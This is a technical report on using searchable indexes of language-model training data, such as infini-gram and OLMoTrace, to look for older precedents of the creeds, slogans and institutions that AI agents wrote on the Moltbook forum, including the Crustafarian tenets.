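# Searching Training Data for the Sources of Doctrines, Slogans and Institutions Produced by AI Agents

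## What have groups of AI agents written, and what would count as a precedent for it?

An AI agent is a language model that acts over many steps, using tools and stored files and sometimes exchanging messages with other agents. In 2026 large numbers of agents began to post on public websites, and some of their output looked like the beginnings of a culture, such as creeds, mottos, invented offices, and a lobster religion with its own scripture. Language models learn from a vast quantity of human writing, so one way to test the originality of an agent-made creed is to search that writing for earlier versions. A precedent here is a text that predates the agents' output and contains its wording, idea or structure.

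Researchers have built tools for searching very large text collections, and others have collected and studied what AI agents post. Nobody appears to have published a study that uses such tools to look for the sources of a religion or institution made by agents. The evidence on how well the tools work therefore comes from other kinds of model output, and the available accounts of what agents wrote are by people who did not search any training data.

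### How a model learns, and what it reads

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model receives a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every candidate for the next one. The training program then computes a penalty, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for one hundredth. The program adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to reduce the penalty, and repeats this over an enormous body of text. The finished model retains the texts only through their effect on its weights, which ranges from habits of style to passages that the model can reproduce word for word.

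In post-training, developers train the pretrained model further on sample answers and on human preferences between answers, until it behaves like the assistant that customers meet. This stage can change a model's stated outlook as well as its manners. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, gave two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, one fresh from pretraining and one after post-training, the same questionnaire about how good, safe, enticing and alive the world is. The pretrained version scored within the human range on three of the four scales and just under it on "enticing"; the post-trained version scored clearly lower on "good", "safe" and "alive". This evidence comes from only one pair of models, but it suggests that web pages alone may not explain a model's creed.

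A model's weights normally stay fixed after training, so its information about its present situation comes from its context, which is everything it can read when it writes. For an agent, that includes instructions, other agents' posts and its own files. *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) describes the files in OpenClaw, the free software behind many of the agents discussed here. HEARTBEAT.md wakes the agent on a schedule. SOUL.md describes its character and loads at every activation. MEMORY.md holds a compressed history, which the agent often compresses itself because a long file leaves less space for work.

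### Moltbook and Crustafarianism

Moltbook is a forum for agents, modelled on Reddit, that went live on 28 January 2026. Michigan Public (2026) reported that the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht built it with the help of an agent, so that bots could spend "SPARE TIME with their own kind". Agents post through a programming interface, in topic communities called submolts. People may only watch, but each agent has an owner who sets it up, can give it a personality and can tell it what to post.

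The site claimed more than 1.5 million sign-ups by 2 February, but *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) found only 15,083 accounts that posted or commented in its crawl of the first twelve days. The paper also noted that a security flaw had exposed weak checks on whether a person or a program ran an account.

Crustafarianism appeared within about a day of the launch. Its lobster imagery was already present in OpenClaw, which had a lobster theme and had earlier been called Clawdbot and Moltbot (to molt is to shed a shell). In *Moltbook*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander identified the founder as an agent named Memeothy, whose title is First Prophet. The first 64 agents to join became the 64 Prophets, and prophets may add verses to the scripture. Memeothy's owner said all this happened "while I slept". Alexander suspected human help, and *The Moltbook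 Illusion* (2026) traces the religion to an agent whose irregular posting times suggest a person was behind it.

The magazine New Humanist credits a different agent, RenBot, which took the title "The Shellbreaker" and produced the Book of Molt. RenBot's post introduced "a religion for agents who refuse to die by truncation". A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and truncation is the loss of whatever no longer fits. In the religion's origin myth, an agent lived in "one brittle shell", which stands for the context window. The shell cracked, "identity scattered", and a divine Claw taught the agent to molt, or "shed what's stale, keep what's true, return lighter and sharper". The text also contains five tenets, three shells, three rituals and 32 verses. Some lines are about software ("Praise the bug report"), while others resemble general self-help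 advice ("One truth beats ten hot takes").

The religion's reported size varies by source. ClawHub's *Crustafarianism*, the church's own page in a directory of add-ons for agents, gives more than 850 members and more than 1,200 verses. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) analysed the first nine days of Moltbook and found 153 posts and 51 subscribers in the Crustafarian submolt. Those posts were about one in 900 of the 137,485 on the whole site in that period.

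### Which five tenets?

Every account lists five tenets, but the lists differ, and the church itself has issued two. One was in the creed that agents joining in the first days wrote into their SOUL.md files by running a command. The other is on the ClawHub page, which gives the church's age as 34 days.

| Early text, written into SOUL.md | Later text, on ClawHub |
|---|---|
| Memory is Sacred | Memory is Sacred |
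| The Soul is Mutable | Question Your Purpose |
| Serve Without Subservience | Serve Without Subservience |
| The Heartbeat is Prayer | Build Meaningful Artifacts |
| Context is Consciousness | The Molt is Coming |

Press reports mostly followed RenBot's book. Koetsier's *AI Agents Created Their Own Religion, Crustafarianism, On An Agent-Only Social Network* and RealClearReligion's summary, *AI Agents Created Their Own Religion, Crustafarianism*, both have "the shell is mutable", while the early church text calls the soul mutable. RealClearReligion also includes "the congregation is the cache", which it explains as meaning that agents should learn in public.

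The early church text is the best one to search for, and the tenets quoted from here on follow its wording. It was circulating by the first weekend, when the chatbot Grok cited "Memory is sacred, context is consciousness" as tenets in a message that Astral Codex Ten reprinted. Its wording is also the closest to the software. Memory, soul, heartbeat and context are all names for parts of an OpenClaw agent, and every tenet except "Serve Without Subservience" attaches a religious or philosophical word to one of these four parts. By the time of the ClawHub page, three of the five tenets had changed and the join script no longer wrote to SOUL.md.

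### The "spiritual bliss" vocabulary

AI agents used religious language before Moltbook existed. In May 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported in the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 (the document that records pre-release tests) that two copies of a model left to talk freely drift into what it called a "spiritual bliss" attractor state. An attractor is a state that a system tends to settle into from many starting points. Stuff (2025) quotes the card on a "consistent gravitation toward consciousness exploration". One transcript, in the forum post *'Spiritual bliss' attractor state*, moves from gratitude, silence and the "eternal dance" to "Namaste". Another, which opens the interview with Bowman and Fish in *Claude Finds God*, includes "All gratitude in one spiral, all recognition in one turn".

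Models from more than one company reach this state, but not all models do. Lopez-Sola and colleagues paired seven models with copies of themselves for 60 messages, starting from "Hello!" and with no task. Four reached the state within the first half of the conversation: Qwen3 235B, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) reports something similar for conversation in general, finding that dialogues between copies start in a common region and then separate as each model moves toward its own typical endpoint.

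*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports a related vocabulary in a quite different experiment, which used a simple evolutionary procedure to produce messages that spread from agent to agent. The messages covered subjects as different as whale conservation and national supremacy, but talk of consciousness and persistence, with words such as "resonance", "echoes" and "mirrors", recurred almost regardless of subject. For a search of training data, these cases are in one way cleaner than Moltbook, because no owner's agenda or crowd of other agents influenced the dialogues between copies. Apart from what the short opening prompt supplied, their vocabulary has to come from training.

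### Doctrines, slogans and institutions

The output falls into three kinds, doctrines, slogans and institutions, which need different searches. A doctrine states what members should hold true or do. One example is "Context is Consciousness", which comes with the explanation that without context "there is no self". A slogan is a short phrase meant for repetition, and its exact words matter more than its argument. On the ClawHub page, the cue "Say it with me" introduces the tenets for members to recite, and the recitation closes with "The Claw extends". Many tenets are both doctrines and slogans.

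An institution is a set of roles and rules that outlasts the post that announces it. The 64 seats for prophets qualify, as do the procedure for joining and the prophets' right to add verses. Moltbook also produced political institutions, including the Claw Republic, whose manifesto Alexander reproduced in part in Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook*. Many of these bodies existed only in writing. Zhang and colleagues found that 47.3% of submolts died within an hour of their creation, and Alexander remarked that the agents were much better at founding things than at continuing them. A search for an institution's precedents should therefore usually compare its charter with older texts, because there is little conduct to compare.

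### Four levels of precedent

An older text can resemble a tenet in its words, nearly in its words, in its idea alone, or in its structure alone.

At the level of the same words, a precedent is an older text that contains the identical run of tokens. For "Serve Without Subservience", any page from before January 2026 with those three words in that order would count, even if it were about waiting tables.

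Two phrases have nearly the same words when the words are in the same order and only one or two have been changed, added or removed. For example, "The Soul is Mutable" and RenBot's "the shell is mutable" differ by a single noun, but neither counts as a precedent for the other until someone establishes which came first. An old sermon containing "the soul is changeable" would count as a precedent.

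A precedent can express the same idea in entirely different words. One possible precedent for "Memory is Sacred" is fourteen years older than Moltbook. In *Memory Religion*, Vostokov (2012) published "A Core Testament of Memorianity", a book of numbered prophecies by a human author who calls himself Memoriarch. A religion centred on memory was therefore already in print, but this doesn't establish whether any model learned from the book or how closely its teaching agrees with the tenet.

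A text can keep the structure of an earlier one while changing both its wording and its subject. "The Heartbeat is Prayer" follows the pattern of prayer at fixed times, in which people regularly interrupt their work to renew a commitment, but puts a timer that wakes a program in place of the prayer. The borrowing is plainer in a verse on the ClawHub page, "In the beginning was the Prompt, and the Prompt was with the Void", which takes the first line of John's Gospel and replaces "Word" with "Prompt" and "God" with "the Void". The Korea Daily's *AI creates a new religion on agent-only social platform* similarly compared Crustafarian doctrine to the first chapter of Genesis.

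As a search moves from matching words to matching structure, it finds more candidate precedents, but each is weaker evidence. A reader can check whether a three-word sequence appears on a page, but almost every movement with a founder and a numbered list of commitments shares some structure with the Church of Molt. A claim of structural precedent therefore needs an argument that the resemblance is specific.

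Dates matter at every level, because a corpus (a large collection of texts) gathered after January 2026 may well contain Crustafarianism's own texts and press coverage of the religion. A careless search would mistake these for precedents.

### Shared beliefs or patterns from training?

Early studies of Moltbook did not establish where the religion came from. Zhang and colleagues counted 50 submolts on religious themes and could not tell whether the agents were coordinating around shared beliefs or reproducing patterns from their training data. Price and colleagues made no claims about provenance, belief or intent, because public traces do not show whether a post came from an owner's prompt or from the agent itself.

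The agents' setting and behaviour both suggest that their writing comes from training. Alexander pointed out that Reddit is one of the main sources of training text, so a model in a Reddit-like forum should imitate Redditors very well. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) tested whether agents' posts change in response to feedback or contact with other agents, and found hardly any effect. How an agent's posts changed over time seemed to depend on its model or first prompt. Li, Li and Zhou also found no shared memory of which agents were influential. Agents that do not influence one another are unlikely to develop a common doctrine together. But these results are for the whole platform, and a submolt with 51 subscribers could behave differently without noticeably changing the overall results.

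Lewis provides the best material for the other side. Lewis studied three agents whose posting patterns rule out a human at the keyboard, and found them using human traditions as engineering rules. The agents checked downloaded skills and stored memories the way Islamic scholars authenticate a saying of the Prophet, by examining the chain of people who passed it on. In at least one case, one agent also appears to have influenced another. Alexander describes an agent that reminded its owner of Islamic prayer times and came to post like a Muslim jurist, and a second agent, Eudaemon_0, that picked up the concept of *ikhlas*, or sincerity, from the first and then mentioned it everywhere. The ideas in both cases are centuries old, but the agents' use of them may be new.

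The two explanations can both be true of the same creed, since human congregations also gather around words they inherited. A corpus search can show whether a tenet's wording was available to be learned, how common it was, and at which level the resemblance holds, but not whether agents share a belief. If "Serve Without Subservience" appeared on hundreds of pages before 2026, the phrase could be explained without a congregation. If a corpus close to the real training data had no trace of it, the agent's files, its owner and the posts it had read would become more likely sources.

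Several groups have published archives of Moltbook posts, which supply the agents' writing for the comparison. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) provides an archive without spam or personal information.

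## How is an exact phrase found in trillions of words?

The comparison is between archives of Moltbook posts and the far larger body of older writing that models learned from. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, publishes all the training data for its OLMo models. For OLMo 2 32B Instruct, this comes to 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. At two bytes per token, reading it all from a disk that delivers a gigabyte per second would take about two and a half hours, and each new phrase would require another full read.

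One way round this is to count all the phrases beforehand. Researchers have long built tables of counts for n-grams, which are runs of n tokens, mostly for n up to five. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Infini-gram* that the five-token table for a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens would fill 28 terabytes. Such tables grow almost exponentially as n rises, and many lines in a creed are longer than five tokens. Instead of a table, their search engine, infini-gram, stores the text and a sorted list of positions in it, which is enough to count a phrase of any length.

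### Sorting every ending of a text

The sorted list is a suffix array. A suffix is an ending of a text, meaning everything from some starting point to the last word, so a text of seven words has seven of them. Take a corpus that consists of one sentence, "memory is sacred and memory is short". Number its words from 1 to 7, write out every ending and sort the endings alphabetically:

| Row | Ending | Starts at word | Word just before it |
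|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | and memory is short | 4 | sacred |
| 2 | is sacred and memory is short | 2 | memory |
| 3 | is short | 6 | memory |
| 4 | memory is sacred and memory is short | 1 | (start of text) |
| 5 | memory is short | 5 | and |
| 6 | sacred and memory is short | 3 | is |
| 7 | short | 7 | is |

The third column, read downwards, is the suffix array: 4, 2, 6, 1, 5, 3, 7. The index needs only these numbers and the text, because a starting point is enough to look up the whole ending. (The fourth column comes into play in the compressed version below.)

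Sorting puts endings with the same opening words next to each other, so all the occurrences of a phrase form one block of rows. The program finds the block's two edges by binary search, repeatedly checking the middle of the remaining rows and discarding the half that cannot contain the edge. For "memory is" it starts at row 4, which begins with the phrase, so the top edge is there or higher up. It then checks row 2, which begins with "is sacred", and row 3. Both sort before the phrase, so the block starts at row 4. Below that, row 6 sorts after the phrase and row 5 matches, so the block ends at row 5. The phrase therefore occurs twice, and the third column gives its positions, words 1 and 5.

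Each look halves the rows that remain, so the number of looks grows very slowly with the size of the corpus. Finding each edge in a list of 4.6 trillion rows takes at most 43 looks. On RedPajama, an open corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, infini-gram took less than 20 milliseconds on average to count a phrase and find all its positions, however long or common the phrase was.

The real index sorts the numbers that stand for tokens, so its order is not alphabetical, but the search works the same way. The index takes seven bytes per token, two for the token itself and five for a starting point, or about ten terabytes for RedPajama. A separator between documents prevents a phrase from matching across the end of one and the beginning of the next. Liu and colleagues built the RedPajama index in about two days on one machine with 128 processors. The index can stay on disk during a search, so searching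 needs no graphics processors and little memory.

### A smaller index

An index that takes seven bytes per token is 3.5 times the size of the tokenised text. Storing one becomes expensive for Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages that supplies most of the training data for language models, because one month's crawl contains eight to ten terabytes of text. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, 2025) replaced the suffix array with an FM-index, a structure from 2000 that both compresses a text and makes it searchable. The FM-index was already widely used in bioinformatics, according to the University of Washington's Allen School (2026).

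An FM-index searches for a phrase from its last word to its first, using the fourth column of the table, which gives the word before each ending. To find "memory is", the program begins with the rows that start with "is", rows 2 and 3. Both have "memory" in the fourth column, so the phrase occurs twice. To extend the search to "and memory is", the program finds the rows that start with "memory is". The first "memory" in the fourth column corresponds to the first row that starts with "memory", and the second to the second, because the words after "memory" determine the order in both places. The rows are therefore 4 and 5. In the fourth column, one has "and" and the other marks the start of the text, so "and memory is" occurs once.

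Because the search never reads the endings, the program can discard them, along with most of the starting points, and keep the fourth column, which is the original text in a different order. This column compresses well because similar continuations tend to have the same word or character before them. Infini-gram mini works with characters instead of words and gives frequent characters shorter codes. It stores starting points for only a sample of rows. For any other row, it steps backwards through the text one character at a time until it reaches a row with a stored starting point.

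The resulting index is about 44% the size of the text. *Navigating the Ocean of Language Model Training Data* (Liu, 2025) reports that the indexes for all the corpora together cover 83 terabytes, including the Common Crawl snapshots from January to July 2025. Building them would take 99 days on one machine with 128 virtual processors, or 19 hours on 137 such machines. Liu, who led the work on infini-gram and helped build the smaller version, reports that the smaller version reduces storage by a factor of twelve. The published figures for DCLM-baseline, a corpus that both services hold, suggest a factor nearer four. At seven bytes per token, the original index would take 30 terabytes for the corpus's 4.34 trillion tokens, while the compressed index takes 7.5.

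Most queries take tens of milliseconds with infini-gram and seconds with infini-gram mini, which is slower because it compresses its index. Either is fast enough for someone searching for a few hundred phrases from a creed.

### From one phrase to a whole response: OLMoTrace

Both engines must be given a phrase to look for, and a creed with 32 verses contains thousands of possible phrases. OLMoTrace, which Ai2 and university researchers built on infini-gram, takes a model's whole response and finds the parts that appear word for word in that model's training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes five steps.

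OLMoTrace first finds every maximal span, which is a run of tokens in the response that also occurs in the training data and is not part of a longer run that occurs there. A span must begin and end with whole words, and it may contain a full stop or a line break only at its end. In tests, the average response had 458 tokens and therefore 105,111 possible spans. OLMoTrace avoids checking them all by making one lookup for each position in the response.

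The toy corpus can show why one is enough. Suppose that a model writes "memory is mutable and memory is sacred". Starting at the first word, the program looks up all seven words at once. The corpus does not contain them, but the binary search still ends at the place where they would stand in the sorted list, between rows 3 and 4. Endings that share more opening words with the query stand closer to that place, so one of the two neighbours must have the longest match. Row 3 has no opening word in common with the query and row 4 has two, so the longest match from the first word is "memory is". The program does the same from every other word, all at the same time:

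| Starting word in the response | Longest run found in the corpus | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, memory | memory is | yes |
| 2, is | is | no, inside "memory is" |
| 3, mutable | none | no |
| 4, and | and memory is | yes |
| 5, memory | memory is sacred | yes |
| 6, is | is sacred | no, inside "memory is sacred" |
| 7, sacred | sacred | no, inside "memory is sacred" |

The program removes spans that lie inside others in one pass down the list, since each of these ends no later than the span before it. The full training data is split across several indexes of up to 500 billion tokens each, so the program repeats the lookup in every index and takes the longest result.

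The second step discards most of these spans. OLMoTrace multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each span and keeps the spans with the smallest products. It keeps at most 5% as many spans as there are tokens in the response, which is 23 spans for a response of average length. A product is small when the span is long, has rare words, or both. For example, if each word in a five-word span makes up one in 100 of the corpus's tokens, the product is one in ten billion. If each word in a three-word span makes up one in 100,000, the product is one in a thousand trillion, so the shorter span ranks ahead. Liu and colleagues also tried keeping the longest spans, but this led to less relevant documents.

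In the third step, OLMoTrace fetches up to ten documents for each remaining span, picking ten at random when there are more. In the fourth step, it joins overlapping spans into one highlight and merges snippets from the same document. A joined highlight may therefore not appear in full anywhere in the corpus. In the toy example, "and memory is" overlaps "memory is sacred". If both survived the filter, OLMoTrace would highlight "and memory is sacred", which the corpus does not contain. A user has to read the documents to see which part of a highlight each one contains.

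The fifth step ranks the documents by BM25, a standard search score based on shared words, with rare words counting more. The query is the user's prompt plus the whole response, so documents on the same subject as the conversation rank high. OLMoTrace sorts the scores into three levels and colours the documents and highlights by level.

The first three steps took an average of 4.46 seconds per response on a machine with 64 virtual processors and 40 terabytes of fast disk. To test relevance, an expert rated the top five documents for each of 98 conversations on a scale from 0 to 3. The first document averaged 1.90, and all five together averaged 1.43. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, ranked the documents much as the expert did but gave slightly lower scores, averaging 1.73 and 1.28. The team then used GPT-4o's ratings to adjust the settings, which raised these averages to 1.82 and 1.50. These scores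 are middling, and they measure whether a document is on the same topic, which is a looser standard than being the source of a phrase.

One of the paper's examples resembles the problem of tracing the agents' creeds. Asked for a story in the style of Tolkien, an OLMo model wrote "I'm going on an adventure", and OLMoTrace matched the phrase to a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. Bilbo says the line in Peter Jackson's 2012 film *An Unexpected Journey*, so the fan fiction was probably quoting it too. The match identifies one text containing the phrase, but there may be many others. Liu and colleagues warn users not to assume that a matched document caused the model's wording or supports its claims.

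The software developer Willison (2025) ran into the same limit in *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*. Willison asked a newer Ai2 model for a short conference biography of Willison, and the model wrongly said that Willison had co-founded the AI company Cohere and now worked at Anthropic. One of the documents the tool displayed was about a different person and matched on "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in". Willison found none of the documents relevant. Biographies are full of such stock phrases, and a match on one of them doesn't explain the false claims.

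### Which models does OLMoTrace cover, and does it still run?

OLMoTrace is part of the Ai2 Playground, a public web page for trying Ai2's models. At launch, OLMoTrace covered OLMo 2 32B Instruct, OLMo 2 13B Instruct and OLMoE 1B 7B Instruct, according to HKUST Library's *Look Inside an LLM with OLMoTrace*. Ai2 extended it to the Olmo 3 family in November 2025, and according to Ai2's *Olmo 3*, two improved versions called Olmo 3.1 joined the Playground that December. A post Ai2 published on 30 November 2026 still links to the Playground.

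This coverage limits the tool's use on text from Moltbook, because OLMoTrace traces only what an Ai2 model has just written. A researcher could ask an Olmo model to repeat the Crustafarian creed and then trace the repetition, but the result would concern Olmo's training data, regardless of which model the prophets ran on. The filter also makes short phrases hard to trace. According to Liu's dissertation, the spans that OLMoTrace selects have a mean length of 10.4 tokens, and most tenets are shorter. "Serve Without Subservience" contains a rare word and might pass the filter in a long response, but "Memory is Sacred" would be less likely to. Direct queries to the two search engines avoid both problems, because they accept any phrase and filter nothing out.

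### The corpora that anyone can search

Both engines have a web page for people and a public API, a web address to which programs can send queries. The sizes below come from the documentation of the two services, infini-gram's *API Endpoint* and infini-gram mini's *API Endpoint*, as it stood in June and July 2026. Corpus sizes are given in tokens for infini-gram and in terabytes (TB) of text for infini-gram mini, where a terabyte is roughly a trillion characters.

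| Corpus | Service | Documents | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full training data of OLMo 2 32B Instruct | infini-gram | 3.16 billion | 4.61 trillion tokens |
| Full training data of OLMo 2 13B Instruct | infini-gram | 3.16 billion | 4.61 trillion tokens |
| Full training data of OLMoE 1B 7B Instruct | infini-gram | 3.16 billion | 4.61 trillion tokens |
| OLMo-mix-1124 (pretraining data only) | infini-gram | 3.08 billion | 4.58 trillion tokens |
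| DCLM-baseline | both | 2.95 billion | 4.34 trillion tokens; 16.7 TB |
| Dolma v1.7 | infini-gram | 3.40 billion | 2.60 trillion tokens |
| RedPajama | infini-gram | 931 million | 1.39 trillion tokens |
| The Pile (training part) | both | 211 million | 383 billion tokens; 1.3 TB |
| C4 (training part) | infini-gram | 365 million | 198 billion tokens |
| Common Crawl, January to July 2025 (seven indexes) | infini-gram mini | 18.5 billion in all | 65.1 TB in all |

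Both services also hold a few small samples that are useful for trying out queries.

The rows overlap, so adding their counts would count some text more than once. For example, the three OLMo models share the same pretraining data, and a web page that stayed online through the spring of 2025 can appear in several monthly crawls. The data behind Olmo 3 has no index, so a researcher has to use OLMoTrace or build an index to search it.

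The newest of these collections is the Common Crawl of July 2025, six months before Moltbook opened, so any text that a query finds in them is older than Crustafarianism. A match does not show whether the agents' models learned from the same pages, a question that arises again with closed training sets.

*A queryable corpus of (almost) all the news in the world*, from the University of Graz, presents a newer index of 1.36 billion articles from Common Crawl's news archive, which begins in August 2016. The index is of the infini-gram mini type and can count a phrase's occurrences by year. This would help to show when a phrase came into use, although the year is that of the crawl, which can differ from the year of publication. The index runs past January 2026, so a search there has to stop at that date. So far, its API works only from the university's own network.

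The evidence that the two main services still work is indirect. Hugging Face, which hosts infini-gram's search page, listed the page as running in March 2026, and the documentation of both services was online that summer. Neither service guarantees constant availability. The quickest check is to run the example query from infini-gram's documentation, which counts "University of Washington" in RedPajama and should return 2,349,754.

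### Queries for two tenets

A request to infini-gram names an index, a type of query and a phrase. The one for the third tenet of the early creed would be:

```
{"index": "v4_olmo-2-0325-32b-instruct_llama",
 "query_type": "count",
 "query": "Serve Without Subservience"}
```

The reply gives the count, the tokens into which the service divided the phrase, and a field called "approx", which is true when the count is an estimate. One request is rarely enough, because the engine looks for exactly the tokens it receives. A fuller set for "Serve Without Subservience" and "The Heartbeat is Prayer" would include these:

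| Query | Service | What it looks for |
|---|---|---|
| `Serve Without Subservience OR Serve without subservience OR serve without subservience` | infini-gram | the whole tenet, with three patterns of capitals |
| `without subservience` | infini-gram | the same ending after any verb, such as "help without subservience" |
| `serve OR service AND subservience OR subservient` | infini-gram | one of the first two words near one of the last two |
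| `Heartbeat is Prayer OR heartbeat is prayer OR heartbeat is a prayer` | infini-gram | the tenet without its article, and a close variant |
| `heartbeat AND prayer` | infini-gram | the two words near each other, whatever lies between them |
| `eartbeat is prayer` | infini-gram mini | the phrase with a capital or a small "h" |

Infini-gram applies OR before AND, the reverse of the usual order in logic, so the third query means (serve or service) and (subservience or subservient). "Near" means that at most 100 tokens separate the two parts, and this limit can be set anywhere from 1 to 1,000. Infini-gram mini has no AND or OR. Its searches are case-sensitive but accept any string of characters, so the last query omits the first letter to match both the capitalized and lowercase spellings.

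AND queries are the closest exact search gets to finding reworded versions of a phrase, though other methods do this better. They also ignore any punctuation between the two parts, whereas a search for the whole phrase "serve without subservience" misses "serve, without subservience" and the same words with a dash. A straight apostrophe in a query does not match a curly one on the page.

### Wrong zeros and misleading counts

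These services can return a count of zero for a phrase that is in the corpus, for several reasons. One is that infini-gram matches tokens, the pieces into which a program called a tokenizer cuts text. It finds a phrase only where the phrase's tokens begin and end in the same places as the query's, and the tokenizer treats the space before a word as part of the word. A query for "a" therefore counts the word "a" after a space and ignores the letter everywhere else. "Serve" becomes a different token at the start of a line or straight after a quotation mark, because it has no space before it, and slogans often appear in these positions. The second query in the table avoids this problem by leaving out the first word of the tenet, and infini-gram mini avoids it by matching characters. However, a character search for "prayer" also counts "prayers" and "prayerful".

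Sampling is a more serious problem, and it affects AND queries with common words. If one part of the query has more than 50,000 matches, infini-gram examines a random 50,000 of the documents that contain it and estimates the total from them. Suppose that a common word occurs in two million documents and that the second word is nearby in ten of these. The sample includes one document in forty, so the chance that it misses all ten and gives a count of zero is (39/40)¹⁰, or about 78%. The documentation gives "birds AND oil" as a query that can return zero for this reason, and "heartbeat AND prayer" runs the same risk. Raising the max_clause_freq setting to 500,000 would reduce the chance of a false zero in this example to about 6%. Another solution is to use a rarer phrase on one side, such as "every heartbeat". A zero with "approx" set to true should never be taken to mean that there are no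 matches.

Large counts can also mislead. The engines count every occurrence, so a phrase that appears twice on one page counts twice, and a slogan in the footer of every page of a website can count thousands of times. The only remedy is to read the matches, which takes two requests in infini-gram. The first, "find", returns the block of matching rows in each part of the index. The second, "get_doc_by_rank", returns the document for any row in the block, with 1,000 tokens of text unless the user asks for more. The text would show, for example, whether "serve without subservience" comes from a sermon or a guide for waiters.

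The rows are sorted, so matches that continue with the same words are next to each other, as are copies of the same page. When there are too many matches to read, rows spaced evenly across the block give a fairer sample than the first ten, which may all come from copies of the same text. A long run of identical continuations suggests that one text accounts for most of the count.

Four of the five early tenets have the form "X is Y", and the sorted list also makes it possible to search for this pattern without choosing Y in advance. An "ntd" (next-token distribution) query takes the beginning of a phrase, such as "Memory is" or "Context is", and returns the tokens that follow it in the corpus, with their counts. If the beginning occurs more than 1,000 times, the result is estimated from 1,000 of its occurrences and can miss rare continuations. Longer beginnings, such as "our memory is", reduce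 this problem.

Finally, the indexes change. In June 2024 infini-gram's *CHANGELOG* (2024) announced that a new version of Dolma would replace the old one within weeks, and the full version of the old index is no longer listed. Others can repeat a published count only if it comes with the name of the index, the exact query and the date.

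## What does a word-for-word match show?

A count above zero shows that somebody has written the phrase before. It doesn't show that the agents' version is connected to the older one, because people who share a language often arrive at the same few words separately. A match is evidence of borrowing when it is unlikely to be a coincidence, and a researcher can estimate that probability.

### The expected number of chance matches

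The estimate starts from what Liu and colleagues call the span unigram probability, the product of a phrase's token frequencies, which OLMoTrace uses to pick out unusual phrases. If a corpus were a random string of tokens, each appearing at its own frequency, this product would be the chance of finding the phrase at any given position. Multiplying it by the number of tokens in the corpus gives the expected count of chance occurrences.

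The table does this for two Crustafarian lines in 4.6 trillion tokens, the size of OLMo 2's training data. The frequencies are round numbers chosen for illustration, and each word counts as one token. The second line comes from the version of the tenets reported in the press.

| Line | Frequencies, word by word | Product | Expected count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory is sacred | 0.0001 × 0.01 × 0.00002 | 2 in 100 billion | about 92 |
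| The congregation is the cache | 0.05 × 0.00001 × 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.00001 | 2.5 in a million billion | about 0.01 |

Random text of this size would contain "memory is sacred" about 92 times, so finding the phrase once, or fifty times, would be weak evidence that the agents took the tenet from anywhere. A count in the tens of thousands would be more informative, since it would suggest that the words were already a set phrase. For "the congregation is the cache", the chance of even one accidental match is about 1%, so a single match would be strong evidence that one writer copied the other or that both drew on a third source.

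This reasoning holds for one phrase at a time. A researcher who tests 1,000 phrases, each with an expected count of 0.01, should expect about ten accidental matches, and each will look striking on its own. To account for this, the researcher can choose a few phrases before searching, or add up the expected counts of all the phrases and compare the total with the number of matches.

### Why the estimate is usually too low

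Real text is not random. Grammar makes some words far more likely after others, so most ordinary phrases occur more often than the product of their frequencies implies. Liu and colleagues used single tokens because storing the frequencies of pairs and triples in advance is harder. Someone with a few dozen phrases can simply look up the pairs in infini-gram and use them for a better estimate:

```
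expected count of "memory is sacred"
  = count("memory is") × count("is sacred") ÷ count("is")
```

This formula multiplies the number of times "memory is" occurs by the share of uses of "is" that have "sacred" straight after them. The expected count would rise from 92 to 1,150 if "is" followed "memory" one time in 20 instead of one time in 100, and "sacred" followed "is" once in 20,000 times instead of once in 50,000. A few hundred matches would then be unremarkable.

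The other line is harder to judge because one correction raises the expected count and another lowers it. If half of all uses of "congregation" and half of all uses of "cache" come straight after "the", each pair is ten times as common as the product implies. Together they raise the expected count a hundredfold, to about one. But "congregation" appears mostly in writing about churches and "cache" in writing about computers. If "cache" is a hundred times rarer in sentences about congregations than elsewhere, the expected count falls back to about 0.01. The line is distinctive because it pairs these two subjects, and a match would be worth reading mainly to see whether the older text pairs them for the same reason.

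An estimate of how often a phrase would occur by chance soon becomes useless if it predicts each word from more than the one before it. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025) scores how unusual an expression is by giving each word a probability that depends on the longest run of preceding words found in the corpus. If the corpus contains the whole phrase, these probabilities multiply to the phrase's own frequency. The predicted count then equals the count that the search returned, so the method can't show whether that count is higher than chance.

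### How much ordinary writing repeats older writing

A more direct way to judge a match is to measure how often human writing matches a large corpus. Much of this work uses n-gram novelty, the share of a text's n-grams that don't occur in the corpus. According to *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity* (Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025), McCoy and colleagues introduced the measure in 2023, and Merrill and colleagues built on it in 2024 by also studying how likely models are to generate n-grams from their training data.

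In *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024) used a related measure of how much of a text could be assembled from older pieces. They choose a minimum length and count the words that are not part of any matching run at least that long. In the toy example from the account of OLMoTrace, the response was "memory is mutable and memory is sacred" and the corpus was "memory is sacred and memory is short". With a minimum of two words, only "mutable" lies outside every match, so one word in seven is unique. With a minimum of three, the opening "memory is" no longer counts as a match, so three words in seven are unique. With a minimum of four, all seven are. Lu and colleagues add up these shares over a range of lengths to get what they call the Creativity Index.

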